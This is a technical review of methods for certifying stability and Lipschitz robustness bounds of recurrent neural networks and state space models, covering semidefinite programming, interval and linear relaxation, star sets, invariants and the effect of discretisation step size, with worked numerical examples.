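De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that this network is input-to-state stable whatever its weights. The size of the hidden state shrinks by at least the factor $\bar\sigma_f<1$ before the new content arrives, so the geometric sum bounds it. For the state gap they obtain the one-step inequality with

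$$a = \bar\sigma_f + \tfrac14\lVert R_f\rVert + \tfrac14\lVert R_i\rVert\,\bar\phi,$$

where $R_f$ and $R_i$ are the gates' weights on the hidden state and $\bar\phi<1$ bounds the new content. Nothing keeps this below 1, and the networks they trained consistently violated the condition.

They conclude that the Chaos-Free Network is not incrementally stable by design. The conclusion is right, but a violated sufficient condition does not prove it, and they give no counterexample. One unit is enough for one. Let

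$$h_t = 0.5\tanh(h_{t-1}) + i_t\tanh(3x_t), \qquad i_t=\sigma(20h_{t-1}-20x_t+10),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and start from $h_0=0$. Feed both runs the input 1 from the second step on, and let only the first input differ. If it is 0.50, the hidden state climbs to 1.44 and stays there. If it is 0.51, the hidden state falls to nearly zero and stays there. Somewhere between the two lies a tipping point, and inputs on either side of it end 1.44 apart however close they are to each other. No function $\gamma$ that vanishes at zero can cover that. The hidden state never leaves the interval from $-2$ to 2, and with zero input both runs would return to zero, as Laurent and von Brecht proved.

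The input gate causes the split because a high hidden state opens it and a low one closes it, which keeps the runs apart. De Carli and colleagues remove this feedback in their Decoupled-Gate Network by setting $R_f=R_i=0$. The constant becomes $a=\bar\sigma_f$, which is below 1 for any finite weights, and the network is incrementally stable by design.

The new network lost little accuracy in their tests. Its fit was 95.6 per cent on a simulated chemical reactor, compared with 96.1 for the Chaos-Free Network, and 92.55 per cent on a four-tank system, compared with 94.03. The reactor comparison used only one test sequence.

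Even when a network is stable by design, the bound can be too large to be useful. Its limit is $b\varepsilon/(1-\bar\sigma_f)$, and $1/(1-\bar\sigma_f)$ again grows exponentially with the gate's weights. With $b=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a row sum of 3, one layer's bound is 0.21. With a row sum of 8 it is about 30, although two hidden states between $-2$ and 2 can differ by at most 4 in any coordinate. Stacking layers makes this worse, because the difference between one layer's states becomes the input change for the next layer, so the factors multiply.

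A convergence theorem can also be mistaken for a Lipschitz certificate. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) proves that the hidden state of a continuous-time network converges exponentially to an equilibrium, if one exists, under conditions on the network's two recurrent matrices. Despite the paper's title, this theorem gives no Lipschitz constant from input to hidden state. Certifying such a model still requires deriving $a$ and $b$ for the discrete update that the computer runs.

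## Tighter bounds for a trained recurrent network

A product of norms is loose because each factor assumes the worst direction for its own step. The input change has to enter the hidden state along the direction that the next transition stretches most, arrive at the step after in that step's worst direction, and so on up to the output. In a trained network these directions rarely line up. Take a tanh network with

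$$W_h=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_x=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input reaches only the second unit, whose state decays quickly, so an input change of size 1 moves the output five steps later by at most $0.1^5=0.00001$. The product of the norms gives a bound of $\sqrt2\times0.9^5\times1$, or about 0.84.

Two groups of methods track the direction of a perturbation. Semidefinite programming bounds the difference between any two runs over all steps at once and returns a single Lipschitz constant. Set propagation starts from one input sequence and a perturbation size, then carries a region of possible hidden states forward step by step.

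### The quadratic constraint on an activation

Let $w$ be the difference between two inputs to tanh and $p$ the difference between the two outputs. Because tanh has slopes between 0 and 1, $p$ has the same sign as $w$ and is no larger. One inequality expresses both facts:

$$p\,(w-p)\ge 0.$$

For an activation whose slopes lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the constraint becomes $(p-\alpha w)(\beta w-p)\ge0$. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) combined such constraints in LipSDP, a method that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a feed-forward network.

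A network with one input and two hidden units shows the gain. Let $y=\tanh(x+b_1)-\tanh(x+b_2)$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Write $d$ for the input difference and $p_1,p_2$ for the differences after tanh. Then

$$(p_1-p_2)^2-d^2+2p_1(d-p_1)+2p_2(d-p_2)=-(d-p_1-p_2)^2\le0.$$

The last two terms on the left are never negative in a real network, so dropping them leaves $(p_1-p_2)^2\le d^2$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, which is half the product bound. The true constant comes arbitrarily close to 1 when the biases are far enough apart.

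The biases cancelled when we took differences, so the bound holds for all biases. When $b_1=b_2$, the output is always zero, but the method still returns a bound of 1.

### One matrix inequality for the whole sequence

In the example, both constraints had the multiplier 2. For larger networks, a solver finds the multipliers. Hamelbeck and Schiffer apply this to recurrent networks in a method they call RNN-SDP. They fix a sequence length $N$ and unroll the network, treating each step as one layer of a feed-forward network with shared weights. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two runs' inputs and $e_t$ the difference between their hidden states, here a vector. The solver looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which diagonal matrices $T_t$ with non-negative entries exist such that

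$$\lVert W_{\text{out}}e_N\rVert^2-\rho\Big(\lVert e_0\rVert^2+\sum_t\lVert d_t\rVert^2\Big)+2\sum_t e_t^\top T_t\,(W_he_{t-1}+W_xd_t-e_t)\;\le\;0$$

for all vectors $d_t$ and $e_t$, including those that no run of the network produces. For real runs the last sum is non-negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive, and $L=\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant for the final output.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector of all $d_t$ and $e_t$. It is never positive if and only if its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix are linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers, so the search is a semidefinite program, in which every local optimum is global. The same $e_t$ appears in the constraints for steps $t$ and $t+1$, so a difference must enter each step in the same direction it left the previous one.

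The solver returns $\rho$ and the multipliers, which together prove the bound if they satisfy the inequality, even if the solver stopped before reaching the optimum. Because solvers work to a tolerance, the returned values may slightly violate the inequality, so it is worth putting them back into the matrix and checking its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is even slightly positive, the proof is incomplete.

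### What RNN-SDP achieved on the tank networks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained recurrent networks to predict the water levels in three tanks from three inflows. They simulated 1,000 sequences of 100 steps, with each tank draining into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level, and used 70 per cent of the sequences for training. A penalty lowered the spectral norm of $W_h$, and training could not end until the norm was below 1.

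Their gradient search adjusted both the original sequence and its perturbation from five random starts, at lengths from 1 to 100. The gap between the certificate and the search result grows with length, reaching about 30 per cent, and they attribute this to relaxation errors that build up over the steps. This is plausible, but the gap could also grow because a hundred inputs are harder to optimise than one, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

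The experiment also doesn't show how much the method improves on the simple norm bound. All 100 networks had $\lVert W_h\rVert_2<1$, so the geometric-sum bound was finite for each, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer did not compute it. They also did not test networks with a norm above 1, where that bound grows exponentially with sequence length and a better method would help most. They write that the method needs a stability guarantee so that a finite constant exists, but every tanh network has a finite constant for a fixed length. Stability matters only if the constant has to stay bounded as the length grows.

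**Initial state.** The constants are highest for short sequences because an error in $h_0$ still affects the output. In the worst pair the search found at length 100, the two input sequences differed only near the end, since the effect of earlier differences would have faded. The largest constant over all lengths, which covers every output, on average equals the value for the shortest sequences. The certificate is nearly exact for those sequences, so the 30 per cent looseness matters mainly to users who trust their initial state and care about late outputs.

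The formula gives an error of 0.1 in a hidden unit the same weight as an error of 0.1 in an inflow. A user who knows that the two differ in scale can give $\lVert e_0\rVert^2$ and the input terms separate coefficients, and the problem remains a semidefinite program.

**Input limits.** If inputs always lie between $-1$ and 1, each tanh receives a limited range of values, and its slopes lie in a narrower range than 0 to 1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute these ranges with interval arithmetic, starting from hidden states between $-1$ and 1. The certified constants fell by only 1.1 per cent on average, and they conclude that this does not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs. A unit's largest possible slope is still 1 as long as its range includes zero, so a range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ raises only the smallest slope, from 0 to 0.18. A narrow range around one known sequence could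 help far more, as in the earlier example of a local certificate around the point 2, but they did not test that case.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer report neither run times nor the width of their networks. With $m$ inputs and $n$ hidden units, the matrix has $mN+n(N+1)$ rows. For three inputs, 32 hidden units and 100 steps, that is 3,532 rows and 3,200 multipliers, and covering every output takes 100 such problems of increasing size. They solve a separate problem for each output because they expected a single problem for the whole output sequence to understate the sensitivity of early outputs. Their example compares ratios for one pair of sequences, and later input changes do lower the ratio for that pair. But the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs, including those whose later inputs agree, so the constant for the whole sequence is at least as large as the constant for any single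 output. One program would therefore bound all outputs at once, though with a larger constant.

Each step's variables interact only with those of the neighbouring steps, so most of the matrix's entries are zero. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, use similar structure. They treat the layers of a feed-forward network as successive time steps of a dynamical system and work through them with a dynamic programming recursion. Their method also covers networks with state space layers.

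### Two steps of interval propagation

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper limit for each hidden unit. Take two tanh units with

$$W_h=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.6\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

no biases and all inputs zero, so the nominal run stays at zero. Suppose the initial state is wrong by up to 0.1 in each coordinate.

In the first step, each unit receives $0.6$ times the sum or difference of two numbers between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The result lies between $-0.12$ and $0.12$, and tanh narrows this range to $\pm0.119$. In the second step, the same calculation with the new limits gives $\pm0.6\times(0.119+0.119)=\pm0.143$, which tanh narrows to $\pm0.142$.

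| | Interval for each unit | True range |
|---|---|---|
| start | $\pm0.100$ | $\pm0.100$ |
| after step 1 | $\pm0.119$ | $\pm0.119$ |
| after step 2 | $\pm0.142$ | $\pm0.072$ |
| after 100 steps | $\pm0.66$ | below $\pm0.00000002$ |

The limits from the first step are exact for each unit on its own. But the matrix turns the square of possible states by 45 degrees, and the interval method draws an upright square around the tilted one. The corners of the new square contain states that no run reaches, and the second step starts from those states too. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) calls this the wrapping effect and reduces it by adding coordinates to the system and using their relations to tighten the limits. Here the useful extra coordinates would be the sum and difference of the two units.

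The norm bound from the previous section is much tighter than the intervals on this cell. The spectral norm of $W_h$ is 0.85, so the state gap shrinks by at least 15 per cent at every step. The growth of the intervals depends on the row sum of absolute entries, which is 1.2, and only the saturation of tanh stops it. In a linear model with the same matrix, the limits would keep growing and pass 8 million after 100 steps. The limits in Thapliyal's recursion for linear models grow in this way. The recursion multiplies the lower and upper limits by the positive and negative entries of $A$ separately, which gives exact limits only for the box that enters each step.

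### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each activation function with one straight line above its curve and one below, over the range of inputs the unit can receive. Each unit's bounds are then linear functions of the original perturbation, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds.

In the two-unit cell, let $a$ and $b$ be the errors in the initial state. The units receive $0.6(a-b)$ and $0.6(a+b)$ in the first step. Between $-0.12$ and $0.12$, $\tanh v$ differs from $0.986\,v$ by at most 0.0012. The first unit's input in the second step is 0.6 times the difference between the two units. The error $a$ drops out of that difference, and what remains is at most

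$$0.6\,(0.986\times1.2\times0.1+2\times0.0012)\approx0.072,$$

within 1 per cent of the true range.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, brought this method to recurrent networks and gave what they believed were the first robustness guarantees for them. They start at a class score and work backwards. At each step they pick the upper or the lower line for a unit according to the sign of its coefficient, then substitute the unit's definition. At the first step, they arrive at a bound $F_j(x)\le c+\sum_t g_t^\top x_t$. If every input may move by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm around its nominal value $\bar x_t$, the largest value of the right-hand side is

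$$c+\sum_t g_t^\top\bar x_t+\varepsilon\sum_t\lVert g_t\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The same procedure with the lines swapped gives a lower bound. The predicted label cannot change if the lower bound for its class exceeds the upper bound for every rival. The lines depend on $\varepsilon$, so Ko and colleagues find the certified radius by binary search. Propagating the difference between two scores as a single output usually gives a tighter bound, because bounding the scores separately allows a different worst-case perturbation for each.

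Gated networks multiply two changing quantities, such as a gate and the cell's contents. Ko and colleagues bound these products with planes instead of lines and use gradient descent to find planes that fit closely.

Their results on handwritten digits show how the certificate weakens with length. They fed each image to the network in 4, 7 or 14 pieces and let every pixel move by up to $\varepsilon$, so the set of allowed changes to the image does not depend on the number of steps. For classical networks with 64 hidden units, the averages were:

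| Steps | Certified radius | Smallest successful attack found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0219 | 0.2957 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2660 | 20 |
| 14 | 0.0087 | 0.3267 | 38 |

The attack was run to succeed rather than to keep the perturbation small, so it accounts for part of each ratio. But the values in the attack column hardly change with sequence length, while the certified radius falls by 60 per cent. The bounding lines for a late step depend on the range that the earlier steps allow, so a loose range at one step pushes the next pair of lines further apart.

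Computing these certificates was slow for gated networks. On long short-term memory networks, 1,000 samples took about four hours on 16 graphics processors at 4 steps and a day at 14.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced PROVER, which optimises the planes for the property being proved. It certified larger perturbations than POPQORN on a sample of ten images. Cert-RNN replaced the lines with zonotopes, which are sets formed by adding line segments. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN had tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster.

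*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) still starts from POPQORN's bounds and refines them when they fail. The linear bounds are loosest for units whose input range crosses zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. If its input ranges from $-0.04$ to $0.09$, the upper bound at zero is 0.028 above the true output. Splitting the range at zero makes the unit exactly linear on each side, but the certificate then has to hold on both branches, and $k$ nested splits can produce $2^k$ cases.

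Lin and Hong therefore split only the units with the largest estimated effect on the predicted class's score, starting with the earliest time steps because an early split narrows the ranges at all later steps. On image and pen-stroke sequences, this method certified more samples than relaxation alone. Its running time grew with sequence length and the number of nested splits.

### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

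A star set describes a region by a centre $c$, some basis vectors $v_i$ and a condition on their coefficients:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\alpha_iv_i \;:\; P(\alpha)\ \text{holds}\Big\}.$$

Multiplying the region by a matrix changes the centre and the basis vectors but not the condition on the coefficients. Different units share the same coefficients, so the dependence between them is preserved. In the two-unit cell, the initial square has basis vectors $(0.1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$ with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. Two multiplications by $W_h$ turn them into $(0,0.072)$ and $(-0.072,0)$, so each unit has the range $\pm0.072$. A nonlinear activation needs extra coefficients to cover its approximation error, and their number grows with every step.

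*NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool built on star sets and notes that they take less computation to multiply and cut than general polyhedra. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extended the tool to gated networks, and *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) extended it to time series of varying length.

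Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes, which also allow coefficients that must be exactly $-1$ or 1. Such a coefficient can record which side of zero a ReLU unit is on, so a single set represents all branches and the result is exact. Each undecided unit at each step adds another binary coefficient. To keep the number of binary coefficients within a limit, Zhang and Xu rank the undecided units by the area of the triangle that a linear relaxation would add, then relax some of them. Their method also runs backwards from an unsafe set of outputs to find the initial states that lead there, which a failed certificate does not identify.

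### Invariants for sequences of any length

All of these propagation methods certify one sequence length at a time. An invariant is a set of hidden states that contains the starting state and that the network cannot leave in one step on any allowed input, so checking a single step covers every length. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search for invariants automatically. Their method reduces verifying a recurrent network to verifying feed-forward ones, and their prototype ran orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method.

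The search's success depends on the shapes it tries. In the two-unit cell, a square is invariant only if it extends to at least $\pm0.66$. A disc of any radius is invariant because the spectral norm is below 1. The disc of radius 0.142 contains the initial square, so neither unit ever moves further than 0.142 from zero. The limit of the geometric sum likewise gives an invariant bound on the state gap, so a contraction proof can make the search unnecessary.

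A search for an invariant can also end without an answer. Humphries and Midgley describe searches that iterate the transition until they find an invariant or reach a depth limit, citing *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) as an example. Zhang and Xu attribute inconclusive results to accumulated approximation errors. Bounded states can still be far apart, so an invariant must describe the nominal and perturbed runs together to bound the gap between their states for every nominal input.

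### Choosing a method

| Method | Inputs covered | Length | Cost and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | all | every length if the one-step constant is below 1 | negligible at any width |
| RNN-SDP | all, or a stated range | fixed | matrix grows with width times length; tested to 100 steps |
| Intervals | around one sequence, or a stated range | fixed | about two ordinary runs of the model; can widen at every step |
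| Linear relaxation (POPQORN) | around one sequence | fixed | tested to 14 steps, and to 128 units at 4 steps |
| Relaxation with splitting (Lin and Hong) | around one sequence | fixed | up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ nested splits |
| Star sets | around one sequence | fixed | coefficients added at each step |
| Hybrid zonotopes (Zhang and Xu) | a stated set of initial states | fixed | exact for ReLU; a binary coefficient for each undecided unit and step |
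| Invariant search | a stated set | every length | one-step checks; may find nothing |

If a controller needs one sensitivity figure for all operating conditions and the model is a small tanh network, semidefinite programming is the better choice, because its bound holds between any two runs. RNN-SDP does not cover gated networks, because the product of a gate and a state is not a slope-restricted function of one variable.

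Linear relaxation suits a given sequence and perturbation size, and it handles gated networks. It is tightest for small perturbations. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the bounding lines can approach the tangent at the nominal run, and the bound divided by $\varepsilon$ then approaches the size of the gradient there, which no valid local bound can go below. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the lines separate and a global constant may become smaller. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

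Fixed-length methods only help with an unending stream up to the length they covered. For such a stream, it makes sense to look first for a norm in which the model contracts, and to search for an invariant if that fails. Intervals are still useful as a first pass, because linear relaxation, hybrid zonotopes and the input-limited version of RNN-SDP all need a range for each unit before they start.

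## Fixed state space models and the effect of step size

In a state space model with fixed coefficients, the difference between two runs follows a linear equation, so we can often write down its worst case exactly, without a relaxation. The step size $\Delta$ appears in that equation in two places, and bounding each separately can make a certificate far too large.

Take one cell of the hidden state that follows the continuous-time equation

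$$\frac{dh}{d\tau} = -\lambda h + x$$

with decay rate $\lambda>0$. The model receives its input as a list of numbers, so it needs a rule for what the input does in between. A zero-order hold keeps the input constant for the length $\Delta$ of each step. During the step, the state moves towards $x_t/\lambda$, where the right-hand side is zero, and its distance from that value shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. Hence

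$$h_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{1-e^{-\lambda\Delta}}{\lambda}\,x_t.$$

The transition is $a=e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ and the input factor is $b=(1-a)/\lambda$. (A learned input coefficient $B$ would multiply $b$, and every bound on the gap, by $|B|$.) If both runs start from the same state and their inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the geometric sum gives

$$e_t \;\le\; b\,\varepsilon\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\Delta t}\right).$$

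The factor $1-a$ has cancelled. A constant shift of the input attains this bound, so the long-run gain, meaning the limit of the worst gap divided by $\varepsilon$, is exactly $1/\lambda$ for every fixed step size. The step size only sets how many steps the gap takes to get there. For $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$:

| | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| transition | 0.905 | 0.9990 |
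| input factor | 0.0952 | 0.0009995 |
| worst gap after 10 steps | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| after 100 steps | 0.0100 | 0.00095 |
| after 1,000 steps | 0.0100 | 0.0063 |
| limit | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A transition $a$ of 0.999 multiplies a steady disturbance by $1/(1-a)$, about 1,000, but the input factor shrinks in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Humphries and Midgley credit Orvieto and colleagues with observing this cancellation earlier. The step size still affects how quickly the state recovers. Once the inputs agree again, a gap of 0.01 takes 24 steps to fall below 0.001 at $\Delta=0.1$ and 2,303 steps at $\Delta=0.001$.

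The cancellation also works for many full matrices. Let $dh/d\tau=Ah+Bx$, and suppose every eigenvalue of $-(A+A^\top)/2$ is at least $c>0$. Then the transition has Euclidean norm at most $e^{-c\Delta}$ and the input factor at most $\lVert B\rVert(1-e^{-c\Delta})/c$, so the gap never exceeds $\lVert B\rVert\varepsilon/c$ at any step size. This bound can be loose for a cell that oscillates as it decays. With a decay rate of 0.1 and a rotation of one radian per unit of time, the geometric sum gives a gain of 10.0 at $\Delta=0.1$ but only 1.0 at $\Delta=2\pi$, because an input held for a full turn mostly cancels its own effect.

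### Bounding the two factors separately

Suppose a user wants one certificate for every step size between 0.001 and 0.1, perhaps because a sensor can run at several sampling rates. The largest transition in that range is 0.9990, and the largest input factor is 0.0952. Putting both into the geometric sum with $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives

$$\frac{0.0952\times0.01}{1-0.9990005}\approx0.95.$$

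The bound is about 95 times the true limit of 0.01 because it combines the input factor of the longest step with the transition of the shortest, though no single step has both.

Humphries and Midgley write the loss for one cell as

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{hi}}}}{1-e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{lo}}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lo}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{hi}}$ are the ends of the range. This ratio is never above $\Delta_{\text{hi}}/\Delta_{\text{lo}}$, which is 100 here, and it is smaller for cells that decay faster. At $\lambda=17$ it is about 48. If the lower end approaches zero, it grows without limit, while the true gain stays at $1/\lambda$. They also measured the loss on a trained selective model with step sizes in this same range. Generic interval propagation gave a limit on the size of the hidden state that was 95.6 times too large in one block and 95.2 times in the other, compared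 with an argument that keeps the factors together.

The same loss can make a verifier reject a correct invariant. With $c_t=x_t/\lambda$, the update is the weighted average $a\,h_{t-1}+(1-a)\,c_t$, so if the old state and $c_t$ both lie between $-1$ and 1, the new state does too. An interval evaluator treats the two occurrences of $a$ as unrelated and takes 0.999 for $a$ and 0.095 for $1-a$. These weights add up to 1.094 instead of 1, so the check fails.

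As with gates, the remedy is to bound $b/(1-a)$ as a single quantity. Under a zero-order hold, it equals $1/\lambda$ for any step size. The bound also holds when the step size varies between steps, as with irregular sampling, provided it varies in the same way in both runs. This is because each new gap is then a weighted average of the old gap and a quantity no larger than $\varepsilon/\lambda$. In a selective model, the perturbation can also change the step size, which adds a further term.

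### The input factor in Mamba's released code

The paper that introduced Mamba describes a zero-order hold, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that the released versions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 keep the zero-order hold's transition $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$ and use $\Delta$ itself as the input factor. They call this combination exponential-Euler and derive it by applying Euler's rule to the input's contribution over a step. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a post on the website of Mamba's co-author Tri Dao, calls it a heuristic that works empirically.

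For a fixed cell, the long-run gain becomes

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-e^{-\lambda\Delta}},$$

which lies between $1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda+\Delta$. At $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gap's limit is 0.0105 for $\Delta=0.1$ and 0.010005 for $\Delta=0.001$. The cancellation survives for small steps, so a certificate still needs no positive lower bound on the step size. But the gain grows with $\Delta$, so it does need an upper bound.

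Other rules for turning a continuous-time model into a discrete one behave differently. Lahoti and colleagues list the rules used by the main model families, and their formulas give the following long-run gains for a cell with $\lambda=1$.

| Rule | Used in | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hold | S4D, S5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trapezoidal | S4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Exponential-Euler | Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 code | 1.05 | 1.58 | 10.0 |
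| Exponential-trapezoidal, equal weights | Mamba-3, which learns the weights | 1.001 | 1.08 | 5.0 |

S4, S4D and S5 are earlier state space models with fixed coefficients. At a step size of $\Delta=10$, the trapezoidal transition is $-0.67$, so a perturbation that alternates in sign builds up, but a constant one does not.

A certificate therefore has to use the same discretisation rule as the deployed code. If exponential-Euler code is certified with the zero-order-hold formula, the true gain exceeds the certified value by 5 per cent at $\lambda\Delta=0.1$ and by 58 per cent at $\lambda\Delta=1$, so the certified value is not an upper bound. Stability also depends on the rule. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures* (Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy, 2024) states as well known that a stable continuous-time model stays stable when discretised with a fixed step size.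 That is true of every rule in the table but not of forward Euler, whose transition $1-\lambda\Delta$ falls below $-1$ once $\lambda\Delta$ exceeds 2.

### Gains for a whole sequence

Most users want a bound on the output of a layer with many cells, and that depends on how the cells' effects add up. In the model $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$, $s_t=Ch_t+Dx_t$, an input change affects the output $k$ steps later through the matrix

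$$G_0=CB+D,\qquad G_k=CA^kB\quad(k\ge1).$$

These matrices form the impulse response, and the output change at step $t$ is the sum of $G_k d_{t-k}$ over all $k$. Three norms of the impulse response are relevant, each for a different perturbation set.

The $\ell_1$ gain is the largest total obtained by summing the absolute values of the entries in one output's row over all $k$. If a perturbation moves each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, it never moves any output coordinate by more than the $\ell_1$ gain times $\varepsilon$.

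The $H_\infty$ norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies, defined as the supremum over $\omega$ of the largest singular value of $\sum_k G_k e^{-i\omega k}$. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that, for a stable model, this norm equals the largest ratio of the Euclidean norm of the whole output change to that of the whole input change.

The $H_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the $G_k$. The size of the output change at any single step is at most this norm times the Euclidean norm of the whole input change.

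Two models with one input and one output show how much the three can differ. The first is the earlier scalar model $h_t=0.9h_{t-1}+x_t$. The second stores recent inputs in its hidden state and uses them to compute $s_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}$.

| Norm | Limit on the input change | Bounded quantity | $0.9h_{t-1}+x_t$ | $x_t+x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ gain | size at every step | output change at every step | 10 | 3 |
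| $H_\infty$ norm | Euclidean, whole sequence | Euclidean, whole output | 10 | 2.24 |
| $H_2$ norm | Euclidean, whole sequence | output change at every step | 2.29 | 1.73 |

In the scalar model, all effects have the same sign, so a constant perturbation is the worst case for both the $\ell_1$ gain and the $H_\infty$ norm, and the two agree. In the other model, the signs differ. An adversary who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the output by $3\varepsilon$ by lowering one input and raising the next two, but no single-frequency perturbation matches that pattern. Using the $H_\infty$ norm to bound the effect of per-step changes would therefore give $2.24\varepsilon$, which is too small.

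Whether the step size matters also depends on the perturbation set. For the zero-order-hold cell, the $\ell_1$ gain and the $H_\infty$ norm are both $1/\lambda$ for any step size $\Delta$. The $H_2$ norm is $\sqrt{\tanh(\lambda\Delta/2)}/\lambda$, which for $\lambda=1$ is 0.22 at $\Delta=0.1$ and 0.022 at $\Delta=0.001$. Sampling the same disturbance 100 times as often raises its Euclidean norm by a factor of 10, which offsets the smaller $H_2$ norm, so the smaller step is not physically safer.

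**Computing the $H_\infty$ norm.** Evaluating the frequency response on a grid gives only a lower bound, since the peak may lie between grid points. A proof can use a matrix inequality that control theorists call the bounded real lemma, which *L2RU* (2025) uses for state space layers that start from zero. One looks for a matrix $P$ with no negative eigenvalues such that

$$h_t^\top P h_t - h_{t-1}^\top P h_{t-1} \;\le\; \gamma^2\lVert x_t\rVert^2-\lVert s_t\rVert^2$$

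for all $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. Summing over the steps cancels all the terms with $P$ except the last, which is not negative, so the output's norm is at most $\gamma$ times the input's. The difference between two runs obeys the same equation as a single run, so $\gamma$ also bounds the effect of a perturbation. Minimising $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program whose size does not depend on the sequence length, unlike RNN-SDP's. For the single cell with output $h_t$, no solver is necessary, because $P=a/(1-a)$ proves the exact value $1/\lambda$.

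The definition of the $\ell_1$ gain contains an infinite sum, and truncating it gives a lower bound. With $\lambda=1$ and $\Delta=0.001$, the first 1,000 terms make up only 63 per cent of the gain. A certificate must therefore add an upper bound on the remaining terms. For a single cell, the terms after the first $K$ sum to exactly $e^{-\lambda\Delta K}/\lambda$. For general linear systems, Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, give upper and lower bounds on this tail, so one can compute the gain to any accuracy.

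To avoid the sum, Rácz and colleagues bound the $\ell_1$ gain by $\lVert D\rVert_2+\lVert B\rVert_2\lVert C\rVert_2/(1-\beta)$ when $\lVert A\rVert_2<\beta<1$. As printed, this bound holds for a single input but can fail for several. For example, if $A=0$, $D=0$ and the output adds two inputs, the true gain is 2, but the formula gives just over 1.41 for small $\beta$. With $n$ inputs, an extra factor of $\sqrt n$ corrects the bound. Even the corrected bound treats $A$ and $B$ separately, so it can lose the step-size cancellation.

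### A forecaster whose worst case is a singular value

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) carry out the Euclidean calculation for Spacetime, a forecaster built from fixed state space layers. An encoder reads the last $\ell$ values of a time series, and a decoder produces the next $h$ values, feeding its own predictions back as inputs.

Their Proposition 3 covers a simplified model with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, in which the small networks inside the layers do nothing. The forecast is then a fixed matrix $H$ times the input window. If the window changes by a Euclidean norm of at most 1, the forecast can change by at most the largest singular value of $H$, and a perturbation along the matching singular vector reaches this certified bound. The actual Spacetime model has nonlinear activations, so the proposition is only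 a guide to its behavior and doesn't certify a bound for it.

The entries of $H$ show where instability enters. Write $A_e,B_e,C_e$ for the encoder's matrices and $A_d,B_d,C_d$ for the decoder's. While the decoder feeds on its own predictions, its transition is $F=A_d+B_dK$, where $K$ is the feedback matrix. If $n=\ell-1-j$ steps separate input $j$ from the end of the window, its effect on forecast value $i$ is

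$$H_{ij}=C_d\,F^i\sum_{m=0}^{n}A_d^{\,n-m}B_d\,(C_eA_e^{m}B_e).$$

Powers of $A_e$ and $A_d$ run up to the look-back length, so if either matrix has a spectral radius above 1, sensitivity can grow exponentially with $\ell$. Powers of $F$ run up to the forecast horizon, so if $F$ is unstable, sensitivity can grow exponentially with $h$. At a spectral radius of 1.05, a look-back of 84 steps would multiply the effect of the oldest input by about 60. When the entries of $H$ grow like this, the true worst case grows with them, so a tighter bound cannot remove the growth.

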